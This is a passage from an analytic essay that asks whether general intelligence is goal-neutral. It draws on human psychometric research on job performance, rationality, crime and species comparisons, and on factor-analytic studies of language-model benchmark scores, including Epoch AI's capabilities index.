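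If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, each correlation can be restated as the probability that someone who scores in the top half will also perform in the top half, which makes the practical difference easier to see. With no correlation, that probability would be 50%.

| Estimate | Correlation | Shared variance | Chance that a top-half scorer is a top-half performer |
|---|---|---|---|
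| Schmidt and Hunter | 0.51 | 26% | 67% |
| Sackett and colleagues | 0.31 | 10% | 60% |
| This century, corrected | 0.22 | 5% | 57% |
| This century, uncorrected | 0.16 | 3% | 55% |

Defenders of the older corrections have replied. *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* argues that restriction depends on the type of test. Among employees, the standard deviation of cognitive scores tends to be about 70% of what it is among applicants, compared with about 90% for personality scores. The correction raises a correlation of 0.30 to about 0.41 if one assumes 70%, and to about 0.33 if one assumes 90%. Ones and Viswesvaran objected instead that cognitive tests have similar uncorrected correlations in both kinds of study, which suggests similar restriction. *A reply to commentaries on revisiting the design of selection systems* disputes this inference, partly because researchers have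 used the names for the two kinds of study loosely.

Most of the studies lack scores for the full set of applicants, which would settle the matter. Sackett and colleagues make no correction when they lack a sound basis for one. Any error this causes is an underestimate, so 0.31 may be somewhat low for the older jobs. But the case against applying one large correction to every study seems convincing, and the figure would return to 0.51 only if many of the hiring procedures had been unusual.

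Everyone in this dispute accepts that the correlation is positive. But employers decide what counts as good performance, and supervisors often supply the ratings, which matters more for the question of goal-neutral power. A clerk who took a job to embezzle money, and did it skillfully, would get an excellent rating until someone noticed and a terrible one afterwards, and neither rating would measure the clerk's skill at embezzling.

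The predictors at the top of Sackett and colleagues' revised list are specific to the job. Structured interviews have an average correlation of 0.42 with job performance, job knowledge tests 0.40 and work samples 0.33. General ability is still a useful predictor, especially for jobs people learn after being hired, but an employer who wants to know whether someone can do a particular task will do at least as well by testing something close to that task.

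### Education, income and other kinds of success

Strenze collected meta-analyses of intelligence and many other outcomes. He defines success as achieving something that is "generally considered desirable in the society". He accepts that individuals may not want what society rewards, but treats those outcomes as worth studying anyway. A selection from his list shows how much the correlations vary:

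| Outcome | Correlation with intelligence | People studied |
|---|---|---|
| Level of education | 0.56 | 84,828 |
| Level of occupation | 0.43 | 72,290 |
| Income | 0.20 | 58,758 |
| Success in negotiation | 0.07 | 862 |
| Happiness | 0.05 | 2,546 |
| Misconduct at work | −0.02 | 12,074 |
| Reoffending | −0.07 | 21,369 |
| Number of children | −0.11 | not reported |

Intelligence accounts for about 31% of the variance in education but only 4% of the variance in income. Income is hard to predict from anything, though. Strenze reports that it has a correlation of 0.29 with education, 0.20 with parents' income and 0.07 with conscientiousness, so intelligence, at 0.20, is among the better predictors.

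The correlations are highest where the outcome most resembles a test. Schools set questions and mark the answers, and universities and employers then use the marks to decide whom to admit or hire. Strenze describes one version of this, the credentialist explanation, in which colleges select students using tests that correlate strongly with IQ, as American colleges have done with the SAT. A high score would then directly cause success by getting the student into college, whatever the score measures. Strenze thinks this is plausible but notes that hardly anyone has tested it.

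His other two explanations are that intelligence helps people solve problems in life, and that a privileged background raises both test scores and success. He concludes that both are partly true. Intelligence predicts success even among people whose parents had similar education, occupations and incomes, and family background still predicts it among people with similar intelligence.

Strenze also considers a theory that bears more directly on which goals *g* serves. The psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa proposed that general intelligence evolved to deal with new kinds of problem. Ancient tasks such as finding food and having children would then rely on specialized brain mechanisms, and intelligence would help mainly with recent inventions such as examinations and salaries. The theory fits the top and bottom of the table. If it were right, human general intelligence would not be goal-neutral,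 because it would be unusually good for novel goals and of little use for some old ones.

The number of children is weak evidence for the theory, however, because it depends on what people want as well as what they can do. The other correlations in the table have the same problem. Suppose half the population tries to make money and the other half doesn't care about it, and that ability and income have the same average and spread in both halves. If ability correlated 0.4 with income in the first half and 0 in the second, the correlation for everyone would be 0.2. A low correlation could therefore mean that intelligence doesn't help with a goal, or that many people aren't pursuing it.

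Negotiation partly avoids this difficulty, because both sides usually want a better deal. Intelligence barely predicts success in negotiation, with a correlation of 0.07, but that estimate comes from only five studies with 862 people. This is too little evidence to conclude much about how well people can get what they want from others.

### Aims that people choose for themselves

To test goal-neutrality in humans directly, researchers would ask people what their goals are, adjust for how difficult each goal is, and check whether ability predicts how much progress they make. The closest large body of research is on rational thinking, which includes weighing evidence fairly and choosing well given one's own goals.

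*Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (Stanovich, West and Toplak, 2013) reviews research on myside bias, the habit of judging evidence in favour of what one already believes or the group one belongs to. In an experiment described in Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought*, some American participants considered whether the United States should ban a German car with a poor safety record. Others considered whether Germany should ban an American car with the same record, and they were significantly more lenient. Of this second group, 51.4% thought Germany should ban the car's sale, and 39.2% thought Germany should keep it off the streets.

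Each person saw only one version, so researchers can't measure bias in an individual answer and instead look at the gap between the two groups. If intelligence protected people from the bias, the gap would be smaller among those with higher scores. Stanovich and his co-authors conclude that the size of myside bias has very little relation to intelligence. In one line of research they describe, people criticized experiments more harshly when the results went against their opinions, and the size of this effect did not correlate with verbal ability.

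The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* extends the finding to other well-known errors, including being swayed by an irrelevant number or by the wording of a choice, which are also largely independent of intelligence when each participant sees only one version of the question. But Burgoyne and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, point out that measures of rationality and fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about novel problems) correlate positively, and they question how distinct the two are. Part of the disagreement may come from the tasks. Many rationality tests are puzzles with a right answer, and only people who see both versions of a question have the clue that their answers should match.

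Most of the myside results also come from university students, whose abilities vary less than the whole population's. This is range restriction again, but it probably isn't large enough to explain the results. If students' scores were 70% as spread out as everyone's, a correlation of 0.30 in the population would shrink to about 0.21 among students, which is still well above zero.

Myside bias is a flawed test of how well people pursue their own ends, because it may help with some of them. It hurts a juror who wants to reach the right verdict, but it may help a football supporter who wants to get on with other supporters. The research shows that intelligent people don't automatically apply their intelligence to being fair, but not that they would be bad at it if they tried.

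A clearer example comes from *Everyday Reasoning and the Roots of Intelligence* (1991), in which David Perkins and his colleagues reported that people with higher IQs produced more arguments for their own side of a public issue, but not for the other side. People on opposite sides have opposite aims, so higher ability apparently helped with either aim, depending on the person's side. This is one of the few results in human psychology that resemble the light in the two-box game, where the same skill serves a goal and its reverse.

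The result is still modest, because counting arguments is a crude way to measure the quality of a case, and many people hold each side of a public dispute and hear others defend it. Competitive debating would offer a better test, since organizers can assign sides at random. Researchers could measure how closely debaters' success in proposing motions correlates with their success in opposing them, and whether test scores predict both equally well.

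Crime involves goals that society punishes instead of rewarding. Strenze's list includes correlations between intelligence and both misconduct at work and reoffending, which are close to zero and slightly negative. But they measure whether people do something, not how well they do it. A negative correlation could mean that brighter people have better legal ways to earn a living. Reoffending is even harder to interpret when researchers count new arrests or convictions, because an offender who never gets caught is recorded the same way as one who has stopped.

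Terrie Moffitt and Phil Silva tested that last possibility in *IQ and Delinquency* (1988). Children caught breaking the law tend to have lower IQs than other children, and one explanation was that cleverer delinquents are just better at avoiding the police. Moffitt and Silva studied New Zealand 13-year-olds who had reported their own delinquency in confidence. If the explanation were right, the delinquents whom the police had missed should have had higher IQs than the ones the police knew about. But the two groups had similar IQs, and both scored lower than the children who reported no delinquency.

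Intelligence therefore didn't noticeably help these children escape detection. But most 13-year-olds' offences involve little planning, so the result may not carry over to fraud or organized crime. A proper test of step 4 would compare offenders attempting the same kind of crime, and relate their test scores to how much they made and how long they avoided arrest. That would separate skill at crime from the decision to commit it, which the broad correlations between intelligence and offending mix together.

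### Humans, chimpanzees and mice

People concerned about AI risk who defend the idea of general intelligence argue from differences between species, not between people. They point out that human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzee brains. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but humans can learn from both and also launch space probes and prove theorems. No human ancestor gained anything from being able to do algebra. They conclude that something about human brains must help with a very wide range of tasks, including ones that evolution never selected for.

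This is a good argument for step 3, the claim that a capacity can extend to tasks outside any test battery. It also avoids a weakness of *g*, which doesn't reflect abilities that everyone has. Its proponents allow that several improvements might have combined to produce the difference.

The comparison is extremely weak statistical evidence, though, because it includes only two species. A straight line always fits two points, so any two abilities at which humans do better correlate perfectly. Humans also differ from chimpanzees in brain size, language, length of childhood, use of their hands, and willingness to teach and copy. The comparison can't show which of these produced the space probes, or whether they all did.

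The psychologist Esther Herrmann and her colleagues tried to find out where human and ape abilities begin to differ. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), they gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 human children aged two and a half. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, judging which of two amounts was larger, or using a stick to reach something. Others were social, such as following a person's gaze, understanding a pointing gesture, or copying someone else's solution to a problem.

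Children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, with about 68% correct. On the social tasks, the children got about 74% correct and the apes about half that. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have done better on both kinds of task. Herrmann and her colleagues concluded that humans have specialized social skills that emerge early and let children absorb the knowledge of the people around them, and that this knowledge then makes them better at everything else.

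The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that human children begin with an all-round advantage, but it is less decisive about adults. Two-year-olds have years of brain development ahead, and an advantage on the physical tasks might appear later for reasons unrelated to social learning. The social tasks may also have favoured the children, since a human experimenter did the pointing and demonstrating, and apes might do better with another ape.

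In *The Evolution of General Intelligence* (2017), Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed the evidence for a general factor in other animals and found that studies of rodents and primates are consistent with one. In a 2003 study, for example, Louis Matzel and his colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks. Mice that learned quickly in one task tended to learn quickly in the others, and one factor accounted for 38% of the variance, well within the usual range for humans.

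Burkart and her co-authors warn that such a factor may not be general intelligence, particularly in primates, and that researchers still need to validate it. Hunger or fear, for instance, could affect an animal's performance on every task. Animal test batteries are also limited in the same way as human ones, because experimenters choose the tasks, and a mouse in a maze is nearly always trying to get food or escape something unpleasant. A general factor in mice makes it less likely that *g* is a product of schooling, but the mouse tests don't extend the evidence to new goals.

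Their preferred explanation for how intelligence evolved also relies on learning from others. On this view, animals with more opportunities to learn from experienced companions acquire more skills, so natural selection favors improvements in their general ability to learn. Social learning and general ability would then have evolved together, so Herrmann's result need not be evidence against general intelligence.

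The anthropologist Joseph Henrich takes the cultural explanation further in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He argues that people owe their success mainly to knowledge built up over many generations, and much less to individual cleverness. His examples include European explorers who struggled in places where local people lived comfortably. In 1861, Burke and Wills ran short of food in the Australian interior and ate a local fern called nardoo. Aboriginal people knew how to prepare it safely, but the explorers didn't follow the full procedure, and they grew weaker and died. They presumably had as much general intelligence as anyone else, but it didn't make up for their lack of local knowledge.

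On this account, a lone human with no inherited knowledge would be much closer in ability to a chimpanzee than an engineer would be. Space probes and the other achievements that defenders of general intelligence cite are products of a civilization rather than of a single brain.

The objection is right that individual brains didn't do this alone, but it doesn't explain a large difference between the species. In the early 1930s, the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a baby chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their own son for nine months. Gua had the same home and teachers but never learned to speak. Human culture can accumulate only in brains that can absorb it. Someone also has to come up with each improvement, however small.

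Culture matters for step 4 in another way, because it stores solutions to problems that people have cared about. Many of these solutions serve harmful goals, such as methods of poisoning and siege warfare, but people haven't spent generations developing methods for goals that no one has had. If much of human power comes from this store, people will be much more effective at familiar goals, good or bad, than at unfamiliar ones that are no harder in themselves.

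### Goals that evolution did not favour

The best human evidence for step 4 comes from what people do with abilities that evolved for other purposes. Evolution favoured brains whose owners left more descendants, but people have used those brains to study prime numbers, live as celibate monks and invent contraception. Contraception is a particularly clear example because it prevents people from having descendants. The knowledge of hormones and anatomy that helps doctors treat infertility also helps them prevent pregnancy, and a contraceptive implant is more reliable than any fertility treatment.

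This shows that a mind can be highly effective at pursuing a goal opposed to the one natural selection shaped it for. It is stronger evidence than a correlation between test scores, because the goal changed and the ability clearly remained. An understanding of how bodies work seems usable for either goal, as the navigation system's map is for either destination.

This evidence generalizes only to a limited extent. The goals on the list are ones people adopted, not a random sample of all possible goals, and most of them still connect to ordinary human motives such as curiosity, comfort, status or faith. Success at a reversed goal doesn't show that people are equally good at both, because preventing a pregnancy and producing one are different problems that differ in difficulty. People are also better equipped for some tasks than others. Nearly everyone learns to walk and few people master calculus,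 although walking is harder for a machine.

Human failures can also come from either a lack of ability or a competing drive, and a measure of goal-neutral power would need to separate the two. Most adults could plan a week of large meals and a week of very small ones equally well, but far fewer could carry out the second plan, because they would get too hungry. A measure based on what they ate would suggest that their ability strongly favours one goal, even though a measure based on their menus would suggest that it serves both equally.

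## How many dimensions language-model benchmark scores have

Step 1 of the argument from test scores to harmful goals is that scores on different tests correlate, and for language models they do in every large set of benchmarks discussed here. The number of dimensions behind the scores is less settled. One study found three factors, others found one, and the largest found a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. The studies' data differ less than their conclusions, and much of the disagreement comes from their methods.

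### Three factors in 2023, one main factor in 2024

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models' scores on 27 tasks from HELM, a suite of language tests. The models included several versions of GPT-3 and ranged from about 0.4 billion to 530 billion parameters. Correlations between tasks were mostly positive and averaged 0.56. Three factors scored best on a criterion that balances fit against simplicity, and Burnell and colleagues interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). The three factors accounted for 82% of the variance.

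"Revealing the structure of language model capabilities" concluded that the capabilities of language models are "not monolithic". One reason to agree is that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions, correlated 0.44 with the reasoning factor but −0.50 with the language modelling factor, a difference that an overall score would hide.

The evidence for exactly three factors is weak, though. Twenty-nine language models are very few for estimating 351 correlations, and the three-factor model fitted badly. Its comparative fit index was 0.70, where 1 is a perfect fit and researchers usually want at least 0.95. However, a second analysis, using a method better suited to small samples, produced a similar set of factors.

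The result is also consistent with a general factor. Comprehension correlated 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, and those two correlated 0.22 with each other. Loadings of 1.00, 0.51 and 0.43 on a general factor would reproduce all three correlations, which would make the general factor nearly identical to comprehension. The sample is too small to be confident in this, since the 95% interval for the 0.22 correlation runs from −0.14 to 0.53.

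Also in 2023, David Ilić reported that a single factor accounted for 85% of the variance in the scores of 1,232 models. The following year, he and the psychologist Gilles Gignac published a more careful analysis, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They started with 3,862 entries from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, removed near-copies until 591 models remained, and compared those models on twelve tests. Every correlation between tests was positive, and the mean was 0.73.

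They had expected a hierarchy like the ones psychologists use for people, with four group abilities under a general factor. That model produced negative variances, which are impossible. A model with only one factor fitted poorly. The model that fitted acceptably had a general factor, a narrower factor for knowledge and reading, and extra links between three pairs of similar tests. Its general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with the 40% to 50% they give as typical for people.

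Nine of the twelve tests used questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Three of those nine covered different areas of knowledge but correlated with each other at 0.98 or 0.99, so their scores were nearly interchangeable. But the lowest correlation among the twelve tests, 0.35, was between two that both took their questions from MMLU's elementary mathematics section. These two tests had only 51 and 41 questions, so measurement error must have lowered their correlation somewhat, but the reliabilities Ilić and Gignac report would still have allowed a correlation of about 0.80. A test's subject is evidently an imperfect guide to which other tests it will correlate with.

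Ilić and Gignac named their factor "artificial general ability" and avoided calling it intelligence. Their battery had no spatial tests. They left open whether the scores mainly reflect intelligence or achievement, meaning expertise a model acquired from its training.

### Newer benchmarks and tests from psychology

More recent data show the same positive correlations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank models. The median rank correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding benchmarks, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

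The small difference between 0.79 and 0.68 is the most informative part of this result. If mathematics and coding relied on unrelated abilities, the correlations across categories should be near zero rather than 0.68. Even so, a correlation of that size leaves more than half the variance in one benchmark's ranking unexplained by the other.

The correlations between individual pairs of benchmarks are unreliable. Epoch AI kept a set of 15 or 17 benchmarks (its page gives both numbers) in which every pair had at least five models in common. With exactly five models, two unrelated benchmarks would have a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. Chance is unlikely to explain the median of 0.73 across more than a hundred pairs, but it could easily explain a high correlation between one particular pair.

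Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. They chose the number of factors by parallel analysis, which keeps only factors larger than random data would produce. It indicated one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor.

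Haznitrama and colleagues see this partly as a weakness of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. They therefore adapted three tests of more basic abilities that psychologists give to people:

- *Raven's matrices.* The model works out which pattern completes a three-by-three grid.
- *Spatial working memory.* The model searches boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes that it could have ruled out.
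- *Wisconsin card sorting.* The model works out an unstated sorting rule from feedback and has to notice when the rule changes.

Ten models took these tests, and their average scores correlated 0.86 with their averages on eleven standard benchmarks. Scores on basic cognitive tests therefore seem to follow the general factor fairly closely, although with only ten models the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is wide, from about 0.50 to 0.97.

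Raven's matrices, which psychologists treat as a standard test of fluid intelligence, were the exception when given in picture form. The models' scores on this version correlated only 0.09 with the benchmark average. They correlated 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles, though only six models had both scores. These samples are too small to establish that picture puzzles lie outside the general factor. Even if all ten models contributed to it, a correlation of 0.09 would be compatible with a true value from about −0.57 to 0.68.

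The result fits with the paper's finding that models did worse with images than with text on all three tests. On the working-memory test, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when a text description accompanied the image. The format made no significant difference to people's scores on the same test. A battery with many more picture tests would probably produce a weaker general factor, because models differ so much in how well they read images.

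### Six structures compared on 4,000 models

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compares possible structures most directly. It uses more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on Hugging Face. The leaderboard's six benchmarks covered following instructions, mixed reasoning problems, hard mathematics, graduate-level science, multi-step "soft" reasoning and general knowledge. The researchers analysed the models' answers to individual questions instead of one score per benchmark, and repeatedly drew random sets of questions to keep the calculation manageable.

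They judged each structure in two ways. First, RMSEA measures how far the correlations a structure predicts are from the real ones, so lower is better. Second, they had each structure predict held-out answers. AUC is the probability that a structure rates a randomly chosen correct answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column gives the average error in the predictions.

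| Structure | RMSEA | AUC on held-out answers | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated factors, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| General factor above six benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Six correlated factors, no general factor | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| General factor plus six independent benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
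| The same, with correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.32 |

Hardy and colleagues preferred a bifactor model, which has a general factor plus six independent benchmark factors. It treats each answer as depending on the language model's level on the general factor, its level on that benchmark's factor, and the question itself.

The table supports a general factor, but less decisively than ranking it first suggests. Six unrelated factors predicted the held-out answers just as well, because a model's other answers on the same benchmark already predict them very well. The six factors did worst on the correlations between benchmarks because they allow no connection between them. The general factor therefore helps explain why benchmarks correlate, but adds little when predicting more of a model's answers on a benchmark it has already taken.

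The one-factor model also had a respectable RMSEA of 0.06, within the limit of 0.08 that Ilić and Gignac used, though Hardy and colleagues reject the model as too simple. The model with six correlated factors predicted far worse than the model with a general factor above six benchmark factors, even though the second is a special case of the first. The more flexible model probably fit chance features of the sample, so its poor predictions don't prove that its structure is wrong.

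Two further results count against treating the benchmark factors as real abilities. When Hardy and colleagues assigned questions to benchmarks at random, the flexible structures still fitted well. Even the best structures could not fully explain how closely some pairs of questions were related. Bifactor models also tend to exaggerate general factors in human data, and Hardy and colleagues note that nobody has studied whether this also happens with language-model data.

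The study also estimated where differences in scores come from. Model size was linked to about 40% of the variance. In a separate breakdown without size, benchmark difficulty accounted for 43%, the contributor who submitted the model for about 9%, and the model's architecture for 4%. Difficulty affects all models alike, so it can't change their ranking. When it is excluded, the contributor accounts for about 15% of the remaining variance. "Contributor" covers everything that goes with the source of a model, including training data and tuning methods, so the figure doesn't measure anyone's skill.

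Some training choices moved the benchmark factors in opposite directions. Models marked as tuned to follow instructions scored much higher on the instruction-following factor and lower on the soft-reasoning factor, though the second effect was less stable. The benchmarks themselves can still be positively correlated, because the benchmark factors describe only what remains after removing the general factor.

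The general factor is also better at sorting models roughly than at identifying the best one. A ranking by the general factor correlated 0.86 with the leaderboard's ranking, and about 90% of the models in the leaderboard's top tenth were in the top tenth of both. But only one of the roughly forty models in the leaderboard's top 1% was also in the general factor's top 1%.

### Why the studies report different numbers

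| Study | Models | Tests | Typical correlation | Structure reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | 0.56 (mean) | Three correlated factors, 82% of variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests, nine from MMLU | 0.73 (mean) | General factor, 66%, plus a narrower one |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | not reported | One factor, 75% |
| Hardy and colleagues | over 4,000 | Questions from 6 benchmarks | not reported | General factor plus six benchmark factors |

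The biggest apparent conflict, between three factors and one, comes partly from how the results are presented. Burnell and colleagues used rotation, which redistributes the shared variance so that each factor lines up with its own cluster of tasks. A broad factor that affects every task rarely remains afterward. Without rotation, the same three dimensions could appear as one broad factor and two narrower ones, and would fit the data equally well. Their data also have one dominant dimension, because a mean correlation of 0.56 among the 27 tasks means that the first principal component accounts for at least 58% of the variance.

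The researchers also used different standards for how many factors are enough. Parallel analysis indicated one factor for Ilić and Gignac and for Haznitrama and colleagues, but Ilić and Gignac also found that one factor couldn't reproduce all the correlations. A dominant factor can coexist with smaller ones that matter.

The factors a study finds also depend on which tests it includes. Four tasks that measured how well models predict text largely defined Burnell and colleagues' language-modelling factor. Neither Ilić and Gignac nor Hardy and colleagues included such tasks, so they could not have found that factor. Near-duplicate tests make a general factor look larger. Replacing the three nearly identical knowledge tests with three tests of different skills would probably reduce the general factor's share.

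Some of the published percentages are for principal components, which account for more of the variance than factors do. For Ilić and Gignac's twelve tests, the mean correlation of 0.73 implies that the first component accounts for at least 75% of the variance, while their general factor accounts for 66%. Krakauer's percentages, including a later fall to 64% on the same four benchmarks, are for principal components, so combining them with the factor percentages to look for a trend would be a mistake.

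### How Epoch's index gives each model one number

The best-known summary of a model's general ability is the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind it, which was designed to compare models released years apart. Such models rarely take the same tests, because old models score zero on the newest benchmarks and new models get nearly everything right on the oldest. But each benchmark shares some models with others, and the method uses these overlaps to put models and benchmarks on one scale.

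The method predicts each score with an equation:

score = 1/(1 + e<sup>−α(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which controls how quickly scores rise with capability. The predicted score follows an S-shaped logistic curve and is 50% when the model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3. In the published estimates, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the equation predicts scores of 23% and 88%. If the slope were 6, the predicted scores would be 8% and 98%. A steep benchmark therefore separates models near its difficulty very well but gives little information about the rest.

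Nobody knows any of these numbers in advance, so Ho and colleagues estimated them all together:

1. They collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with three scores or fewer.
2. They started every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1.
3. A computer adjusted all the numbers to make the squared differences between predicted and actual scores as small as possible, with a small penalty to discourage extreme values.
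4. They fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

The last step is necessary because many sets of numbers give the same predictions. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does halving them all and doubling the slopes. For the public index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The index requires at least four benchmark results for each model.

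The equation gives each model a single capability value, so the method would produce a single scale even if models differed along several dimensions. Suppose a mathematics benchmark and a coding benchmark have the same difficulty and slope, and one model scores 90% in mathematics and 10% in coding while another does the reverse. The index would give both models the same capability and predict 50% for both on each benchmark. All four predictions would be wrong by 40 points, and readers could not detect the error from the published number.

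Ho and colleagues write that capability "of course" can't be captured cleanly by one number, and that they assumed a single number because it was the simplest option. Evidence for a general factor therefore has to come from how well their equation predicts the scores. It accounted for an average of 71% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. These are good figures for such a simple equation, but it had been fitted to the same scores.

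The errors were also systematic. Claude models did better than predicted on a software-engineering benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. A separate principal component analysis of nearly the same data found a second dimension that reflects a similar pattern.

Epoch AI reports that the index has a median correlation of 0.90 with the individual benchmarks. Some of that correlation is automatic, because the index is calculated from those same benchmarks. The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would give it about twice the weight without adding any questions.

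### Which model is ahead, and by how much

Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that nothing in the data supports this. The scores can show that one model is more capable than another, but the sizes of the gaps come from the logistic curve Epoch chose.

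On the standard curve with a slope of 1, a model that scores 27% is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty and a model that scores 88% is two units above it, so the models are three units apart. A differently shaped S-curve could fit the scores about as well and make the gap larger or smaller. The method also assumes that every benchmark has a curve of the same basic shape, which can only be shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the scores determine only the order of the models. Mokken scaling is a statistical method for this case.

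Ho and colleagues calculated a conversion that shows how much the intervals between models can change with the scale. They compared their capability estimates with time horizons measured by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. Capability closely tracked the logarithm of the time horizon. On the capability scale, OpenAI's o1-mini is 53% of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5. If we convert all three capabilities to time horizons with their formula, it is only 15% of the way. Both scales put the models in the same order, and we can't tell from benchmark scores which one gives the true distance.

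The index's units would have a consistent meaning in terms of odds only if all the benchmarks had the same slope. Each extra unit of capability would then multiply a model's odds of success by the same amount on every benchmark. But one unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7 on a benchmark with a slope of 1, and by about 20 on one with a slope of 3. Even with equal slopes, according to the essay, the units would measure success at answering benchmark questions, which need not be proportional to mathematical or programming ability.

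The problem gets worse when the benchmarks change along with the models. If newer benchmarks separate similar models more sharply, steady progress can look like acceleration. According to the essay's calculations, benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. The essay suggests that this may explain part of the apparent speed-up in the index that year, but describes the evidence as far from conclusive.

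None of this weakens step 1, because rank correlations use only the order of the models. Epoch's median of 0.73 would be the same on any scale that preserved that order. The argument does affect claims about how fast general capability is rising. It is also a reason to be careful with the percentages of variance, since most of them depend on the sizes of the gaps between scores.

### Near-copies, missing scores and tests that are too easy

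A larger worry for step 1 is that many of the models in the samples are not independent. Many entries on public leaderboards are fine-tunes, which are existing models that someone has trained a little further. Others are mergers of existing models or compressed copies. If a sample of 1,000 models consists of ten originals with a hundred almost identical variants each, it contains roughly ten independent observations. A correlation of 0.73 would have a 95% interval of about 0.70 to 0.76 with 1,000 independent models, but 0.19 to 0.93 with ten.

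Ilić and Gignac repeated their analysis on samples of 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models, removing more near-copies each time, and got very similar results. This is reassuring, but they made the smallest sample by comparing the models' names and numbers of parameters, which would miss two fine-tunes of the same original with unrelated names. Hardy and colleagues correct for related models when estimating what affects the scores, but not when comparing the six structures. Their 4,000 models therefore provide much less independent evidence for the general factor than 4,000 unrelated models would.

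Missing scores cause a different problem. Ho and colleagues' data fill only about one in five cells in a table of 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They fitted the equation to the scores that existed, and Epoch AI calculated the correlation between each pair of benchmarks from the models with scores on both. Some methods need a complete table, so researchers either drop models and tests or impute (estimate) the missing scores. Imputation is risky here because estimating a missing coding score from a model's results in other subjects assumes the correlation that the analysis is supposed to test.

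Scores are also not missing at random, because developers choose which results to publish and may choose the flattering ones. Epoch AI tries to limit this bias by running some benchmarks itself and using independent leaderboards, which report both good and bad results.

Tests can also become too easy to be informative. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, one extra unit of capability raises a score from 50% to 73%, but near the top the same unit raises it from 98% to just over 99%. Random errors and faulty questions can hide a one-point difference, so a saturated benchmark may stop correlating with others even though the models still differ in ability. Benchmarks that are too hard have the same problem at the bottom of the scale. A weaker general factor could therefore mean that models have become more specialized, or that some of the tests no longer distinguish between them.

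### How far step 1 holds

These problems make the size of the general factor uncertain, but they are unlikely to have created the positive correlations. Noise and saturation generally weaken correlations, and removing thousands of near-copies did not eliminate the pattern. It also appears in small and large groups of models, on old and new benchmarks, and in rankings as well as scores. We can accept step 1 for text-based tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and reasoning, with a typical correlation of perhaps 0.5 to 0.8 between tests when the models vary widely in ability.

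The evidence is weaker for tasks that depend on images, where the most relevant result comes from at most ten models. Step 1 doesn't require a single dimension, and the best-fitting statistical models of these data have more than one.

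## Why language models' scores rise together

Language models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, but the correlations don't establish the cause. Step 2 of the argument from test scores to harmful goals attributes the correlations to a single capacity inside the models, and step 3 extends that capacity to untested tasks. A rival explanation is that the scores rise together because companies train their models on everything customers want and spend money to improve each score.

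### One ability or many purchases

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations, which it calls the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. In the deep world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the contingent world, models can have many separate abilities, and developers have to improve each one separately. They do so because customers demand models that are good at many things.

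AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models were trained only to predict the next piece of text, yet they overtook specialized programs at a wide range of language tasks.

Benchmark scores look much the same whether they depend on a single ability or on separate skills that developers with more money can train more. Suppose a single ability accounts for 70% of the variance in each of ten benchmark scores. Any two benchmarks then correlate at 0.7, and the first principal component accounts for 73% of the total variance. Now suppose the ten benchmarks need ten unrelated skills, and richer developers buy more training data for all of them. If total spending accounts for 70% of the variance in each score, and the rest comes from separate decisions about each skill, both figures are the same as before.

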